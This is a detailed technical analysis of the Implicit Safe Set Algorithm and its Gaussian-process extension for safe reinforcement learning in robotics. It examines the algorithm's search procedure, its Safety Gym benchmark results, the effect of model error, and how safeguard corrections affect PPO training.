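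Bisection can also converge to an edge that isn't the nearest one. Suppose the safe actions in the one-component example are those from −4 to −2 and those at or below −7. The downward ray from 6 again brackets the region between −1.5 and −9.5, which now contains three edges. The first midpoint, −5.5, is unsafe, so AdamBA keeps the half from −9.5 to −5.5 and ends up at −7. It misses the safe action at −2, which is 5 units closer to the nominal action. Lemma 4 still holds, because it only requires the returned action to be near some edge.

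Phase two can even return an action further from the nominal action than the anchor is. Suppose the safe actions are those from −4 to −2 and those at or below −9.6, and the anchor is again −3. Starting from the nominal action, 6, the search tests 3.75 and −0.75, which are unsafe, and then −9.75, which is safe. Bisection leads to about −9.6, almost 16 units from the nominal action, although the anchor is only 9 away. ISSA could avoid this by keeping the anchor as a candidate and returning the closer of the two.

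In 2021, Zhao and colleagues claimed in Proposition 2 that the algorithm finds a "local optimal" solution, which would mean that no safe action in the immediate neighbourhood is closer to the nominal one. The action (−2, 6) is a counterexample, because (−2, 5.9) is also safe and slightly closer. In the journal version, Proposition 2 is weakened to claim only a "sub-optimal" solution, though "local optimal" remains in Lemma 5 and some of the proofs. The older wording is correct only along the ray, where an unsafe action always lies within ε of the returned one, on the side facing the nominal action.

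None of this weakens the safety guarantee, because every action that ISSA returns has met the decrease condition. A poor choice lowers the agent's reward, because the robot departs further from the nominal action than necessary.

### How many directions are enough?

Zhao and colleagues measured this cost for a robot with two action components, on the same four-hazard task they used to compare values of k. They ran ISSA with three, five and ten directions and scaled the results so that the largest value of each measure is 1:

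| Directions | Computing time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.301 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.511 | 0.826 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The agent earned about a quarter less reward with three directions than with ten, and using more than ten brought no further improvement. The simulator used about 98 per cent of the computing time, so the search time depends almost entirely on the number of queries.

The timings also help with an ambiguity in the published procedure. The pseudocode in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* doubles β during the outreach and does not reset it before the next ray. If implemented literally, this would make most of the later rays ineffective. After the downward ray in the worked search, β has grown from 0.5 to 8, so the next ray would start with a step of 8 in an action space only 20 wide. It would probably jump over narrow safe regions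 or leave the action space almost immediately.

The running instructions for TairanHe's public code do not mention β, so they do not show whether it is reset for each ray. But in the experiment, the average time per direction was almost the same with three, five or ten directions. If β had carried over from one ray to the next, later rays would have left the action space sooner and used fewer queries, so the average should have fallen as directions were added. The experiments therefore probably used a version that resets β for every ray. Anyone who implements ISSA from the pseudocode should add this reset, which also makes the rays independent, so that they can run in parallel.

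Zhao and colleagues argue that with unlimited directions, ISSA would reach every point on the edge and therefore find the nearest safe action. This is true for a half-space, within the tolerance ε, as long as no ray leaves the action space too early. It is not true in general, because each ray returns at most one edge point and can step over narrow safe regions. In the one-component example with the safe band from −4 to −2, there are only two directions, and both fail with a first step of 0.5, however many times AdamBA draws them.

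## Results in Safety Gym

Zhao and colleagues tested ISSA in Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe exploration that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, and passed the agents' actions through the safeguard. They call this combination PPO-ISSA. In their main result, PPO-ISSA never violated a safety constraint and still earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of other safe reinforcement learning methods.

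PPO-ISSA had zero violations in every task. Its cumulative reward, reported as 95 per cent of that earned by other safe reinforcement learning methods, is harder to interpret, partly because those methods had no simulator in which to test actions before taking them.

### The robot and its tasks

Most of the experiments use Safety Gym's Point robot, which moves on a flat floor. Its action has two components, one for driving and one for turning. The agent receives measurements of the robot's own motion and a simulated lidar signal with 16 values for each type of object.

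In the Goal task, the robot drives to a goal, and a new goal then appears at a random place. The reward at each step is how much closer the robot has moved to the goal, plus 1 on arrival. In the Push task, the robot must push a box into the goal, and the reward includes the progress of both the robot and the box.

With this reward, a robot that drives away from the goal to get around an obstacle loses some reward but regains it on the way back. If a goal is 2 metres away and has a radius of 0.3 metres, every route to it earns about 2.7 in total. Detours take longer, however, so the robot reaches fewer goals per episode. A lower return (total reward per episode) in the Goal task therefore usually means that the robot reached fewer goals.

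The obstacles are hazards and pillars, none of which move. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, incurring a cost equal to its depth inside the circle. Pillars are solid, and each step in contact with one incurs a cost of 1.

The researchers built eight test suites from these parts. The name of each suite lists the task, the type and number of obstacles, and their size, which is also the value of d_min in the safety index. Goal-Hazard4-0.15, for example, is the Goal task with four hazards of size 0.15. They trained every method five times on each suite, with different random seeds.

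### The baselines

Plain PPO ignores costs, so it shows what an agent earns without any safety measures. The other three baselines try to limit the cost:

- PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward, and increases the weight of the penalty while the average cost is above a limit.
- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update of the policy so that the estimated average cost stays within the limit.
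- PPO-SL adds the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues to PPO. Its linear model predicts costs here.

The researchers set the cost limit to zero for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. They otherwise kept Safety Gym's hand-tuned default settings, with 30,000 steps of experience per training iteration for every method. Those defaults were presumably tuned for a higher cost limit, so the two methods might do somewhat better with settings tuned for a limit of zero.

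### Costs and returns

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports three measures for each suite. The return and the average cost per episode come from the last five epochs of training. The cost rate is the average cost over the whole of training, so it includes the early period when the policy is close to random. The paper divides every value by the corresponding value for plain PPO. In this table, each cell gives the return first and the cost rate second:

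| Suite | PPO-ISSA | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO-SL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Hazard1-0.05 | 1.077 / 0 | 1.003 / 0.859 | 1.012 / 0.944 | 1.038 / 1.110 |
| Goal-Hazard4-0.05 | 0.961 / 0 | 0.983 / 0.797 | 1.022 / 0.676 | 1.014 / 0.963 |
| Goal-Hazard1-0.15 | 1.008 / 0 | 1.086 / 0.760 | 1.011 / 0.398 | 1.018 / 1.048 |
| Goal-Hazard4-0.15 | 0.895 / 0 | 0.948 / 0.645 | 0.932 / 0.303 | 1.038 / 1.063 |
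| Goal-Pillar1-0.15 | 1.056 / 0 | 0.968 / 0.239 | 0.976 / 0.494 | 1.017 / 1.063 |
| Goal-Pillar4-0.15 | 0.965 / 0 | 1.035 / 0.159 | 1.060 / 0.221 | 1.094 / 0.780 |
| Push-Hazard1-0.15 | 0.841 / 0 | 1.124 / 0.384 | 0.872 / 0.228 | 1.107 / 0.610 |
| Push-Hazard4-0.15 | 0.727 / 0 | 0.720 / 0.748 | 0.758 / 0.385 | 0.914 / 1.212 |

PPO-ISSA has a cost rate of zero in all eight suites, and its cost per episode at the end of training is also zero. No other method reaches zero in any suite. The cost rate averages 57 per cent of plain PPO's for PPO-Lagrangian, 46 per cent for CPO, and 98 per cent for PPO-SL. In five of the eight suites, PPO-SL has a higher cost rate than plain PPO, which is not designed to avoid obstacles.

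The baselines did best with pillars. In Goal-Pillar4-0.15, PPO-Lagrangian had 84 per cent less cost than plain PPO and a slightly higher return. PPO-ISSA had no cost, but its return was 7 per cent below PPO-Lagrangian's. The baselines did worst with a single hazard of size 0.05, where their cost rates were close to plain PPO's. At the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost per episode was 1.587 times plain PPO's. But a robot rarely crosses such a small circle, so a few extra crossings can change the ratio a lot, and the table doesn't give the absolute costs.

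PPO-SL has the same cost per episode (0.948) and cost rate (1.063) in Goal-Hazard4-0.15 and Goal-Pillar1-0.15, which looks like a copying error. The two suites have different obstacles and measure cost differently, so both values are unlikely to match to three decimal places by coincidence. The error, if it is one, does not affect PPO-ISSA's results or the 95 per cent figure, which depends only on returns.

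### When the safeguard costs reward

PPO-ISSA's return is on average 94 per cent of plain PPO's. Almost all of the loss is in the suites with four obstacles, where the average is 89 per cent. With one obstacle, it is just under 100 per cent. One would expect this pattern from a safeguard that slows the robot near obstacles and otherwise leaves the agent's actions unchanged.

In three suites, PPO-ISSA got a higher return than plain PPO. The safeguard only removes options, so plain PPO could in principle have learned to drive exactly as PPO-ISSA did. A ratio above 1 must therefore come from training. The corrections may have helped the agent find a good policy, or the difference may be random variation between seeds. The same explanations could apply to PPO-Lagrangian's return of 1.124 in Push-Hazard1-0.15. The table gives no spread across seeds, so differences of a few per cent may mean little.

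The Push results are clearly worse. PPO-ISSA's return was 84 per cent of plain PPO's with one hazard and 73 per cent with four. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but a robot has to push the box from the correct side, and a detour won't help if a hazard blocks that side. With four hazards, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had similarly low returns, so much of the loss may come from avoiding hazards, whatever the method. With one hazard, however, PPO-Lagrangian's return was a third higher than PPO-ISSA's.

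### Why the baselines kept violating the constraints

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* attributes the failures of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO to trial and error. Because the cost rate includes the start of training, trial and error makes a cost rate of zero practically impossible.

It is less clear that such methods must still violate constraints at the end of training. PPO and CPO explore by choosing their actions partly at random, so if the final measurements come from training episodes, this randomness may cause some of the remaining cost. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, 2021) reports that a different learner's converged policy had zero violations in every test environment and performed comparably to model-based methods. One test used a real controller from an autonomous vehicle. That result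 is about the finished policy, whereas ISSA is meant to protect the robot during training as well.

PPO-SL should have had an advantage, because it corrects actions before the robot executes them. Its linear model predicts the next cost as

c(next state) ≈ c(x) + g(x)·u,

where the vector g(x) gives the estimated effect of each component of the action. The paper offers two reasons for its failure. The first is that the simulated dynamics are highly nonlinear, which makes the linear prediction inaccurate. The second is that PPO-SL uses the cost function as the user defined it, so there may be no action that lowers the cost, as in the heat map for the distance-only index.

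The cost function may also have made PPO-SL's safety layer less effective. The cost of a hazard is zero everywhere outside the circle, so moving the robot from 1 metre away to 0.9 metres away doesn't change it. If the safety layer learned from this cost directly, g(x) would be close to zero until the robot was almost at the edge, and the layer would not have made the robot brake before then. A pillar gives even less warning, because its cost jumps from 0 to 1 on contact. This would explain why PPO-SL's costs were so close to plain PPO's. A safety layer trained on distance and closing speed would have been a stronger baseline.

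### What "95% ± 9%" means

To get this figure, the researchers divided PPO-ISSA's return by that of each of the three safe baselines in each of the eight suites. The 24 ratios have a mean of 0.954 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The lowest (0.748, in Push-Hazard1-0.15) and the highest (1.091, in Goal-Pillar1-0.15) are both against PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-ISSA had the higher return in 7 of the 24 comparisons.

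The "± 9%" is therefore the spread across tasks and baselines, not a confidence interval for the mean. The 24 ratios aren't independent, because each of PPO-ISSA's returns appears in three of them. If we average the three ratios in each suite and treat the eight averages as a random sample of tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean runs from about 89 to 102 per cent. This interval is only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the suites themselves and the calculation leaves out the variation between seeds.

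The average also combines results that differ greatly by task. PPO-ISSA earned 98 per cent of the baselines' return in the six Goal suites and 87 per cent in the two Push suites. Results for a robot trained to move objects will probably be closer to the Push figure.

The choice of baselines has a smaller effect. PPO-ISSA earned 96 per cent of PPO-Lagrangian's return, 98 per cent of CPO's and 91 per cent of PPO-SL's. PPO-SL is meant to be a safe method but hardly reduced the cost. Excluding it would raise the average to 97 per cent.

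### The four-legged robot

The researchers separately tested the methods on Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 action components and an 80-dimensional state. They used the Goal task with one hazard of size 0.15 and again trained each method with five seeds. PPO-ISSA had no violations and the highest return of all the methods. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had much lower returns than plain PPO. The researchers note that the original Safety Gym benchmarks showed the same pattern, and they conclude that constrained methods have trouble learning complex movements such as walking.

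This result shows that the search can work with 12 action components. It is less informative about the safety index, because the design rule assumes that the robot can produce any acceleration and turning rate within fixed limits, whatever its current state. According to the paper, low-level velocity controllers allow the four-legged model to meet this condition, but the paper gives measured limits only for the Point robot. A walking robot's ability to brake depends on which feet are on the ground, and a robot that has fallen over may not be able to steer.

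A single hazard is also an easy test while Doggo is still learning to walk, because the robot probably moves too slowly to approach the hazard at a dangerous speed. Staying safe is harder once Doggo can run, and a suite with four hazards would have tested this better.

### Do the settings satisfy the design rule?

The published values of k satisfy the design rule only if the Point robot's top speed is low enough, and the paper does not report that speed. The rule requires more clearance than the stopping distance, so a robot whose k is somewhat too small can still stop in time. The absence of violations in the experiments is therefore consistent with some states having no safe action. Counting the steps at which the search found no action that met the decrease condition would check this directly, but the paper doesn't report such a count for the training runs.

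The required decrease η was zero in every benchmark run, so the safeguard had to keep a positive index from rising but did not have to lower it. The list of settings omits σ, the safety margin, which matters most for the pillars. By definition, d_min includes the radii of both the robot and the obstacle, but the benchmark sets it equal to the obstacle's size. If 0.15 is the radius of a pillar and σ is 0.04, as in the example command in TairanHe's code, the index allows the robot's centre to come within 0.19 metres of the pillar's centre. That leaves 4 centimetres for the robot's body. Since PPO-ISSA never touched a pillar, either the runs used a larger margin, or the 0.15 already includes the robot, or the agent never used the last few centimetres.

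### Is the comparison fair?

All five methods trained for the same number of steps, but PPO-ISSA used the simulator far more. Before each step, ISSA queries the simulator at least once to check the nominal action, which alone doubles the number of simulated steps. If the action fails the check, ISSA searches along ten directions, which takes many more queries.

The paper reports search times instead of numbers of queries, so the total can only be estimated. Suppose that one nominal action in ten fails the check and that each search takes 100 queries, or ten per direction. An iteration of 30,000 training steps then needs 30,000 queries for the checks and 300,000 for the searches. Counting the training steps themselves, PPO-ISSA would use the simulator 12 times as much as plain PPO. A learning curve plotted against training steps would not include these extra queries.

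The extra queries explain PPO-ISSA's safety record, because it can try an action that leads into a hazard, check the result, and restore the simulator to its earlier state without the benchmark recording a violation. When a baseline tries the same action, the benchmark records one. The queries don't explain PPO-ISSA's returns the way extra training data would, because the published algorithm uses the predicted states only to decide which actions are safe.

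In these experiments the simulator is a perfect model, because the same program answers the queries and moves the robot. The safeguard presumably also reads exact distances and speeds from the simulator, while the baselines' policies have to work with the lidar signal. A real robot would have neither a perfect model nor exact measurements.

Zhao and colleagues do not discuss the unequal use of the simulator, but their case for taking safety measures in advance suggests that the task requires ISSA's additional knowledge. A method that learns only from experience has to make mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* also argues that safety should weigh heavily against reward, because a single violation by a real robot can destroy property or endanger lives.

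This is a good reason to use a simulator if one is available. It also means the most useful comparison would be with other methods that have the same simulator, but the benchmark includes none. The simplest such method would test 100 random actions and execute the safe one closest to the nominal action. If it did as well as AdamBA with the same number of queries, the line search would add little for a robot with two action components. Testing AdamBA with a distance-only index could show how much of the safety comes from the index. The published experiments cannot separate the effects of the index, the search and the simulator.

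There is a smaller imbalance in the tuning. The researchers compared different values of k and numbers of search directions on Goal-Hazard4-0.15, one of the benchmark's eight suites. Ten directions gave the best return there, and they also used ten for the Point robot. They do not describe a similar search for the baselines.

The comparison also favors the baselines in one way, because they could and did drive through hazards to reach goals sooner. PPO-ISSA never took such a shortcut, yet its returns are close to theirs. The results therefore support the conclusion that, with an exact simulator, a robot can avoid a few stationary obstacles throughout training while usually giving up little reward in the Goal task.

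### Results from 2021 in a paper from 2025

The journal version repeats the main benchmark results of the 2021 conference paper, including the 95% ± 9% figure and the returns for three, five and ten search directions, so it should not count as independent confirmation. All of these results come from the group that developed ISSA.

The baselines are older still. PPO and CPO date from 2017, the safety layer from 2018, and the PPO-Lagrangian baseline from the Safety Gym report of 2019. Both abstracts describe them as "state-of-the-art", which was reasonable in 2021. The journal paper cites newer constrained methods, including state-wise constrained policy optimisation from the same laboratory, and a 2025 study by Bejarano and colleagues that trains agents together with a safety filter. It also cites newer collections of test tasks, but it does not test ISSA on them or against any of the newer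 methods.

Others can repeat the experiments with the public code, but they should check the settings first, because the example command in TairanHe's instructions sets k to 1. That is at least twice the value used in the published runs and would probably lower the return.

A follow-up, *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022), uses the same kind of line search but replaces the exact simulator with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from data and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. This makes the guarantee weaker. If the index is at or below zero, it stays there at the next step with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of failure.

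## What the black-box model must supply, and what happens when it is wrong

ISSA tests actions on a model, so its guarantee holds for the real robot only if the model's predictions are right. In Safety Gym every prediction was exact, but a model of a real robot will sometimes be wrong.

### What a query involves

For each candidate action, the model must return the state the robot would reach one control step later. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes deterministic dynamics, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. It leaves random effects to future work.

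In Safety Gym, the safeguard undoes each trial by restoring the physics simulator, MuJoCo, to its earlier state. The restored state must include any hidden quantities, such as the memory of a motor controller, or the next query will start from a slightly different state. A neural network that takes the state and action as inputs and keeps no memory between queries does not need to be restored.

Nobody can rewind a real robot, so its safeguard has to query a separate copy, such as a digital twin (a simulator that engineers keep matched to one machine). Before each search, the safeguard sets the copy to the robot's measured state, so sensor errors also affect the predictions.

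The safeguard uses the predicted state only to get each obstacle's distance and relative speed, because the safety index depends on nothing else. An error in the predicted angle of a wheel matters only if it changes one of these. If the obstacles move, the model must also predict their motion. Even a perfect model of the robot will give a wrong index if a person suddenly turns towards the robot.

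The offline stage also needs limits on relative speed, acceleration and turning. A designer can measure them on the robot or take them from the simulator. Zhao and colleagues took acceleration limits from the simulator for CTrigger, the component that stops the robot from circling an obstacle, by applying extreme actions and recording the result. If the limits come from a simulator with unrealistically strong brakes, the error will distort both the design of the index and the queries, so checking one against the other will not reveal it.

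### Is ISSA "model-free"?

ISSA is model-based by the usual convention in reinforcement learning, because it predicts the result of an action before the robot executes it. A model-free method such as PPO learns from experience without predicting the next state. Planning with a learned neural network counts as model-based, even if nobody can interpret the network. Zhao and colleagues use the terms differently. They call the older safe set algorithm model-based because it needs equations of motion, and ISSA "model-free" because it does not. The group's follow-up, *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, lists ISSA among the methods that assume a known model, and describes the black-box model it requires as "hard to obtain in practice".

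The index also contains knowledge of the system, including the robot's top speed and braking limits, so "black-box" is a better label than "model-free". The search has the advantage of working without formulas or gradients, but the safeguard as a whole requires a lot of information about the robot.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that the model's prediction of the next φ is wrong by at most e. An action that passes the test then guarantees only that

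φ(next state) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0} + e.

A robot that starts with φ at or below zero can therefore end the step with φ as high as e.

For example, a robot drives straight at an obstacle at 1 metre per second, with n = 1, k = 0.45, σ = 0.04, d_min = 0.15 and control steps of 0.1 seconds. It can command any acceleration a between −2.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared, and its index is exactly zero. In one step the distance shrinks by 0.1 + 0.005a and the closing speed changes by 0.1a, so the index changes by

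0.1 + 0.005a + 0.45 × 0.1a = 0.1 + 0.05a.

With η = 0, every command of −2 or below passes the test. If the agent's original command is to keep driving, the search returns −2, the edge of the safe action set.

Now suppose the brakes have worn and deliver only 90 per cent of the commanded deceleration, but nobody has updated the simulator. The robot decelerates at 1.8 instead of 2, and its index rises to 0.01.

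The 4-centimetre margin that σ provides covers this one increase, but not a series of them. When η = 0 and the index is positive, the decrease condition only requires that the index not rise any further, so 0.01 becomes the new baseline and the next step adds another 0.008. If the agent keeps trying to drive on, the robot loses 18 per cent of its speed in each step and the increases shrink at the same rate, so they add up to 0.01/0.18, or about 0.056. This is more than σ, and the robot comes to rest about 1.6 centimetres inside d_min.

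A positive η prevents this build-up. If η is at least e, the next predicted value must be zero or less whenever the index has risen to e, so the true index never exceeds e. In the example, η = 0.01 is enough to keep the robot outside d_min. The benchmark runs used η = 0, but the index did not drift because the simulator was exact.

The designer can also tighten the test itself and require

predicted φ(next state) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0} − e.

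An action that passes this test meets the original decrease condition even if the prediction is too low by e. The cost is a smaller safe action set. This table shows the effect in the example, where e is the error at full braking:

| Share of braking delivered | e | Commands that pass the tightened test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −2.5 to −2 |
| 90% | 0.0125 | −2.5 to −2.25 |
| 80% | 0.025 | −2.5 only |
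| 70% | 0.0375 | none |

At 70 per cent, the robot really has no safe action, since even full braking raises the index by 0.0125. But if a cautious designer sets e to 0.0375, the set of safe actions is also empty when the brakes are perfect. Phase two of the search would then try finer and finer grids without ever finding a safe action, so the safeguard needs a fallback, such as full braking.

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a test of the same form for discrete time steps. The test subtracts a constant from the right-hand side to allow for how far the robot moves between decisions. Zhao and colleagues do not use this constant to cover model error, and write that they do not analyse the accuracy of the black-box dynamics. A designer with an imperfect model would have to estimate e and add it to the constant.

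One experiment shows what a wrong model can do, although it was designed to compare continuous and discrete time. A simulated robot with directly controlled speed and turning rate moved in steps of 0.01 seconds. The index fell steadily until it was below zero when the queries used the same step length, but it jumped to a large positive value between the 50th and 60th steps when the queries used steps of 0.00001 seconds. The equations were the same in both cases, but an action that lowers the index at first can raise it over a period a thousand times as long.

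### A model that estimates its own error

A fixed e has to cover the model's worst prediction, so it is too cautious everywhere else. The 2023 conference paper *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* instead estimates the error separately for each action, using a method called the Uncertainty-Aware Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (UAISSA).

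The Gaussian process in UAISSA takes a state and an action together as its input z and predicts the next state from recorded data. For every input, the Gaussian process gives a mean μ, which serves as the prediction, and a standard deviation s, which measures the uncertainty. Both depend on a kernel, a function that expresses how closely related the outputs at two inputs are likely to be. For a single output with recorded values y,

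μ(z) = c(z)ᵀ C⁻¹ y and s²(z) = κ(z, z) − c(z)ᵀ C⁻¹ c(z).

Here κ is the kernel, C is the matrix of its values for all pairs of recorded inputs, and c(z) is the vector of its values for z paired with each recorded input.

For example, if the kernel is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two inputs, and the only recorded value is 2, then the prediction at the recorded input is 2, with a standard deviation of zero. At a distance of 1, the prediction is 1.21, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At a distance of 3, the recorded value has almost no influence, so the prediction is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1.00.

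The uncertainty is zero at recorded inputs only because the method assumes noise-free measurements. Zhao and colleagues suggest removing noise from real data beforehand.

The method then multiplies s by a factor β, chosen so that the true next state lies within βs of the prediction with probability at least 1 − δ. If L is the most that φ can change per unit of change in the state, then the highest plausible value of the next φ is

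U(x, u) = φ(μ(x, u)) + L·β·s(x, u).

An action counts as safe if U(x, u) < max{φ(x) − η, 0}, and the line search labels candidates by U instead of the simulated φ. The term Lβs replaces e. Suppose that φ(x) is zero, and that the model predicts an index of −0.05 for one action, with a margin of 0.06, and −0.02 for another, with a margin of 0.015. Adding the margin to the prediction gives U = 0.01 for the first action, which fails, and U = −0.005 for the second, which passes even though its predicted index is higher.

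### Choosing the data and the index together

The larger margins could leave some states without a safe action. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* therefore chooses the training data and the index parameters together, before the agent starts learning.

The designer covers the state space with a grid so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point, the designer tries actions until one raises ḋ, the rate at which the distance to the obstacle grows, by at least half of the increase that is achievable in every state. The designer records this action and the resulting next state, then fits the Gaussian process to the records. If τ is too large for the resulting uncertainty, the designer halves it and starts again.

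The index has σ = 0 and n = 1, which leaves only k to choose. At grid point i, let D_i be the distance that the robot loses in one step under the recorded action, and let g_i be the increase in ḋ. The rule is

k > max{1, (η + D_i) / (g_i − m)}

for every grid point. The margin m covers the gap between a real state and the nearest grid point, the effect of this gap on the next state, and the remaining uncertainty of the Gaussian process. If η and m are zero, the fraction is the distance covered in one step divided by the speed lost in that step, or v/|a| for very short steps. This is the braking time from the design rule for an exact model, so model uncertainty acts like weaker brakes.

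The published formula for k gives two parts of the margin the wrong sign, so greater uncertainty in the model could lead to a smaller k. The proof in the appendix subtracts every part of the margin, and implementations should follow the proof.

The argument that a fine enough grid will always work also has a gap. Zhao and colleagues write that the extra margins vanish as τ goes to zero, but their upper limit on the uncertainty contains the product of τ and the number of samples. In a four-dimensional state space, halving τ can multiply the number of samples by 16, so this product grows. The limit is probably too loose, since the actual uncertainty should fall as data are added, but a discretization argument based on this limit does not guarantee that the halving ever stops.

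The requirement that in every state some action can raise ḋ is too strong as written. A bounded state space includes a state in which the robot is already retreating as fast as possible, so no action can raise ḋ there. The paper's argument for the requirement concerns only states in which the robot isn't retreating, so a weaker version would probably be enough.

The data are also hard to collect on a real robot. The grid includes states in which the robot is moving fast and very close to an obstacle, and someone would have to put the robot in each of them. Each grid point also has only one recorded action, chosen for its effect on safety, so the model may be very uncertain about the actions the agent would prefer.

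### Does δ apply to one step or to a whole run?

The main theorem of *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* guarantees safety with probability 1 − δ, but only for a single step. If δ is 1 per cent and the risk at each step is independent, the robot has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 steps safely and about a two-in-a-billion chance of getting through 2,000. Such a guarantee would be almost worthless for a robot that takes many actions per second.

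But the risks are not independent, because the dynamics are deterministic and the Gaussian process does not change after the offline stage. If a prediction is wrong, it will be wrong every time it is made. The probability describes the designer's uncertainty about the true dynamics.

Whether δ covers a whole run therefore depends on β. The paper defines a well-calibrated model using a probability of 1 − δ for each state-action pair separately, which supports only the one-step claim. For the robot-arm experiment, however, the paper takes β from a 2019 theorem by Lederer and colleagues that covers all pairs at once, so with probability 1 − δ no prediction is wrong by more than the stated limit. The total risk across all steps and all runs with that model is then 1 per cent, so the paper's own theorem could have claimed much more.

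This stronger guarantee still requires a kernel that suits the real dynamics. A kernel for smooth motion would be a poor choice for a robot that bumps into things, because a collision changes its speed abruptly. The true risk could then be much higher than δ.

### Experiments with the learned model

Zhao and colleagues first tested UAISSA on a simulated arm with two joints, which had to avoid a wall 1 metre from its base. The state consisted of the angle and speed of each joint, with each speed limited to 0.1 radians per second. With δ = 1 per cent and η = 0.05, the procedure gave τ = 0.174, which required 2,516 samples, and a k of just 2.54. Zhao and colleagues assumed they knew the limits on how fast the dynamics and distances can change, so the method still needed some information besides the data.

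They then sampled 100 combinations of joint speeds at each position of the arm. Many states had no safe action with k = 0.1, but every sampled state had one with k = 2.54. In two runs of 2,000 steps, the true index stayed below the upper bound U. Finer grids require more data, but they brought U closer to the true index, which makes the safeguard less cautious.

The length of these runs is unclear. The paper gives a time step of 1 millisecond, so 2,000 steps would last two seconds, and a joint within the speed limit could turn at most 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. But in the paper's sample data point, a joint with a speed of 0.1 radians per second turns 0.01 radians in one step, which implies a time step of 0.1 seconds.

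A grid was not practical for Safety Gym, where the model's state has 12 components even without the lidar signal, which the authors left out because it is hard to predict. They replaced the Gaussian process with a deep Gaussian process, an approximation that can handle much more data, and acknowledged that the theoretical guarantee no longer holds. The results for one Goal suite and one Push suite, relative to plain PPO, were:

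| Method | Goal: return | Goal: cost rate | Push: return | Push: cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-UAISSA | 0.939 | 0.00965 | 0.884 | 0.00060 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.079 | 0.79350 | 1.008 | 0.35270 |
| CPO | 1.022 | 0.43588 | 0.990 | 0.25780 |
| PPO-SL | 0.997 | 1.03483 | 1.011 | 1.07102 |

UAISSA cut the cost by 99 per cent or more but, unlike ISSA with an exact simulator, did not reduce it to zero. Its return was below the average of the three safe baselines, by about 9 per cent in the Goal suite and 12 per cent in the Push suite. PPO-SL is the most informative comparison, because it also learns a model from offline data but does not estimate the model's error. Its cost was slightly higher than plain PPO's.

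The paper describes these results as agreeing with its probabilistic guarantee, but they can't confirm the guarantee, because it does not apply to the deep Gaussian process. The Goal suite's cost rate of about 1 per cent is the total cost relative to plain PPO's. It is unrelated to the δ of 1 per cent in the arm experiment, which is the probability that the guarantee fails.

The training data for these experiments came from the first million steps of an ordinary PPO agent without a safeguard, which took 2.5 hours to record. The reported cost rates almost certainly leave this phase out, since a million unprotected steps would have pushed them far above 0.06 per cent of plain PPO's. Collisions during this phase do no damage in a simulator, but a real robot that collected its data this way would have the same early collisions that ISSA is supposed to prevent.

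## What the agent learns while the safeguard corrects it

A safeguard that changes an agent's actions also changes the experience the agent learns from. The PPO-ISSA agent may propose driving straight at a hazard, but ISSA makes the robot brake instead, and the environment returns the reward for braking. If the learning algorithm credits this reward to the wrong action, it can push the policy in the wrong direction. Even if it credits the right one, the agent can finish training and still propose unsafe actions that ISSA has to replace.

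### Two actions, one reward

At each training step, the policy draws a nominal action from a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian, and ISSA may replace it before the robot acts. After many such steps, PPO updates the policy from the recorded actions and rewards.

PPO also trains a second neural network, the critic, which estimates the total reward to expect from each state. The advantage of a step is the amount by which it turned out better than this estimate. PPO makes recorded actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the policy's Gaussian has mean μ and standard deviation s, a recorded action a pushes the mean in proportion to

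advantage × (a − μ) / s².

PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, but the first step of each update has this form. When ISSA corrects an action, a could be either the proposed action or the executed one.

In the earlier search example, only actions at or below −2 are safe. Suppose the policy's mean in this state is 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The policy proposes 6, ISSA executes −2, and the step is 0.1 better than the critic expected. The push on the mean is 0.1 × (6 − 5) = 0.1 if the learner records 6, but 0.1 × (−2 − 5) = −0.7 if it records −2.

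The second push comes entirely from the critic's error, even though it moves the policy towards the safe actions. The safeguard changes almost every proposal in this state to −2, so a small change in the mean doesn't affect what the robot does, and the correct average push is zero. Recording the proposals gives that average because they fall above and below 5 equally often, so their pushes cancel. Recording the executed action instead multiplies every advantage by −7. If the critic overestimates the state by 0.1, the advantage is −0.1, and the mean moves up by 0.7, further away from the safe actions.

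Even with a perfect critic, the policy update is wrong if ISSA corrects only some of the proposals. Suppose actions at or below 0 are safe, the policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward equals the executed action. A small increase in the mean raises the executed action only in the half of cases where ISSA does not intervene, so the correct gradient with respect to the mean is 0.5. Recording the executed action instead of the proposal gives an estimate of 0.34. With one action component, this error only makes the step too small, but with several it can also turn the step in the wrong direction, because it affects only the part of the action that ISSA changes.

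### The proposed action is the right one to record

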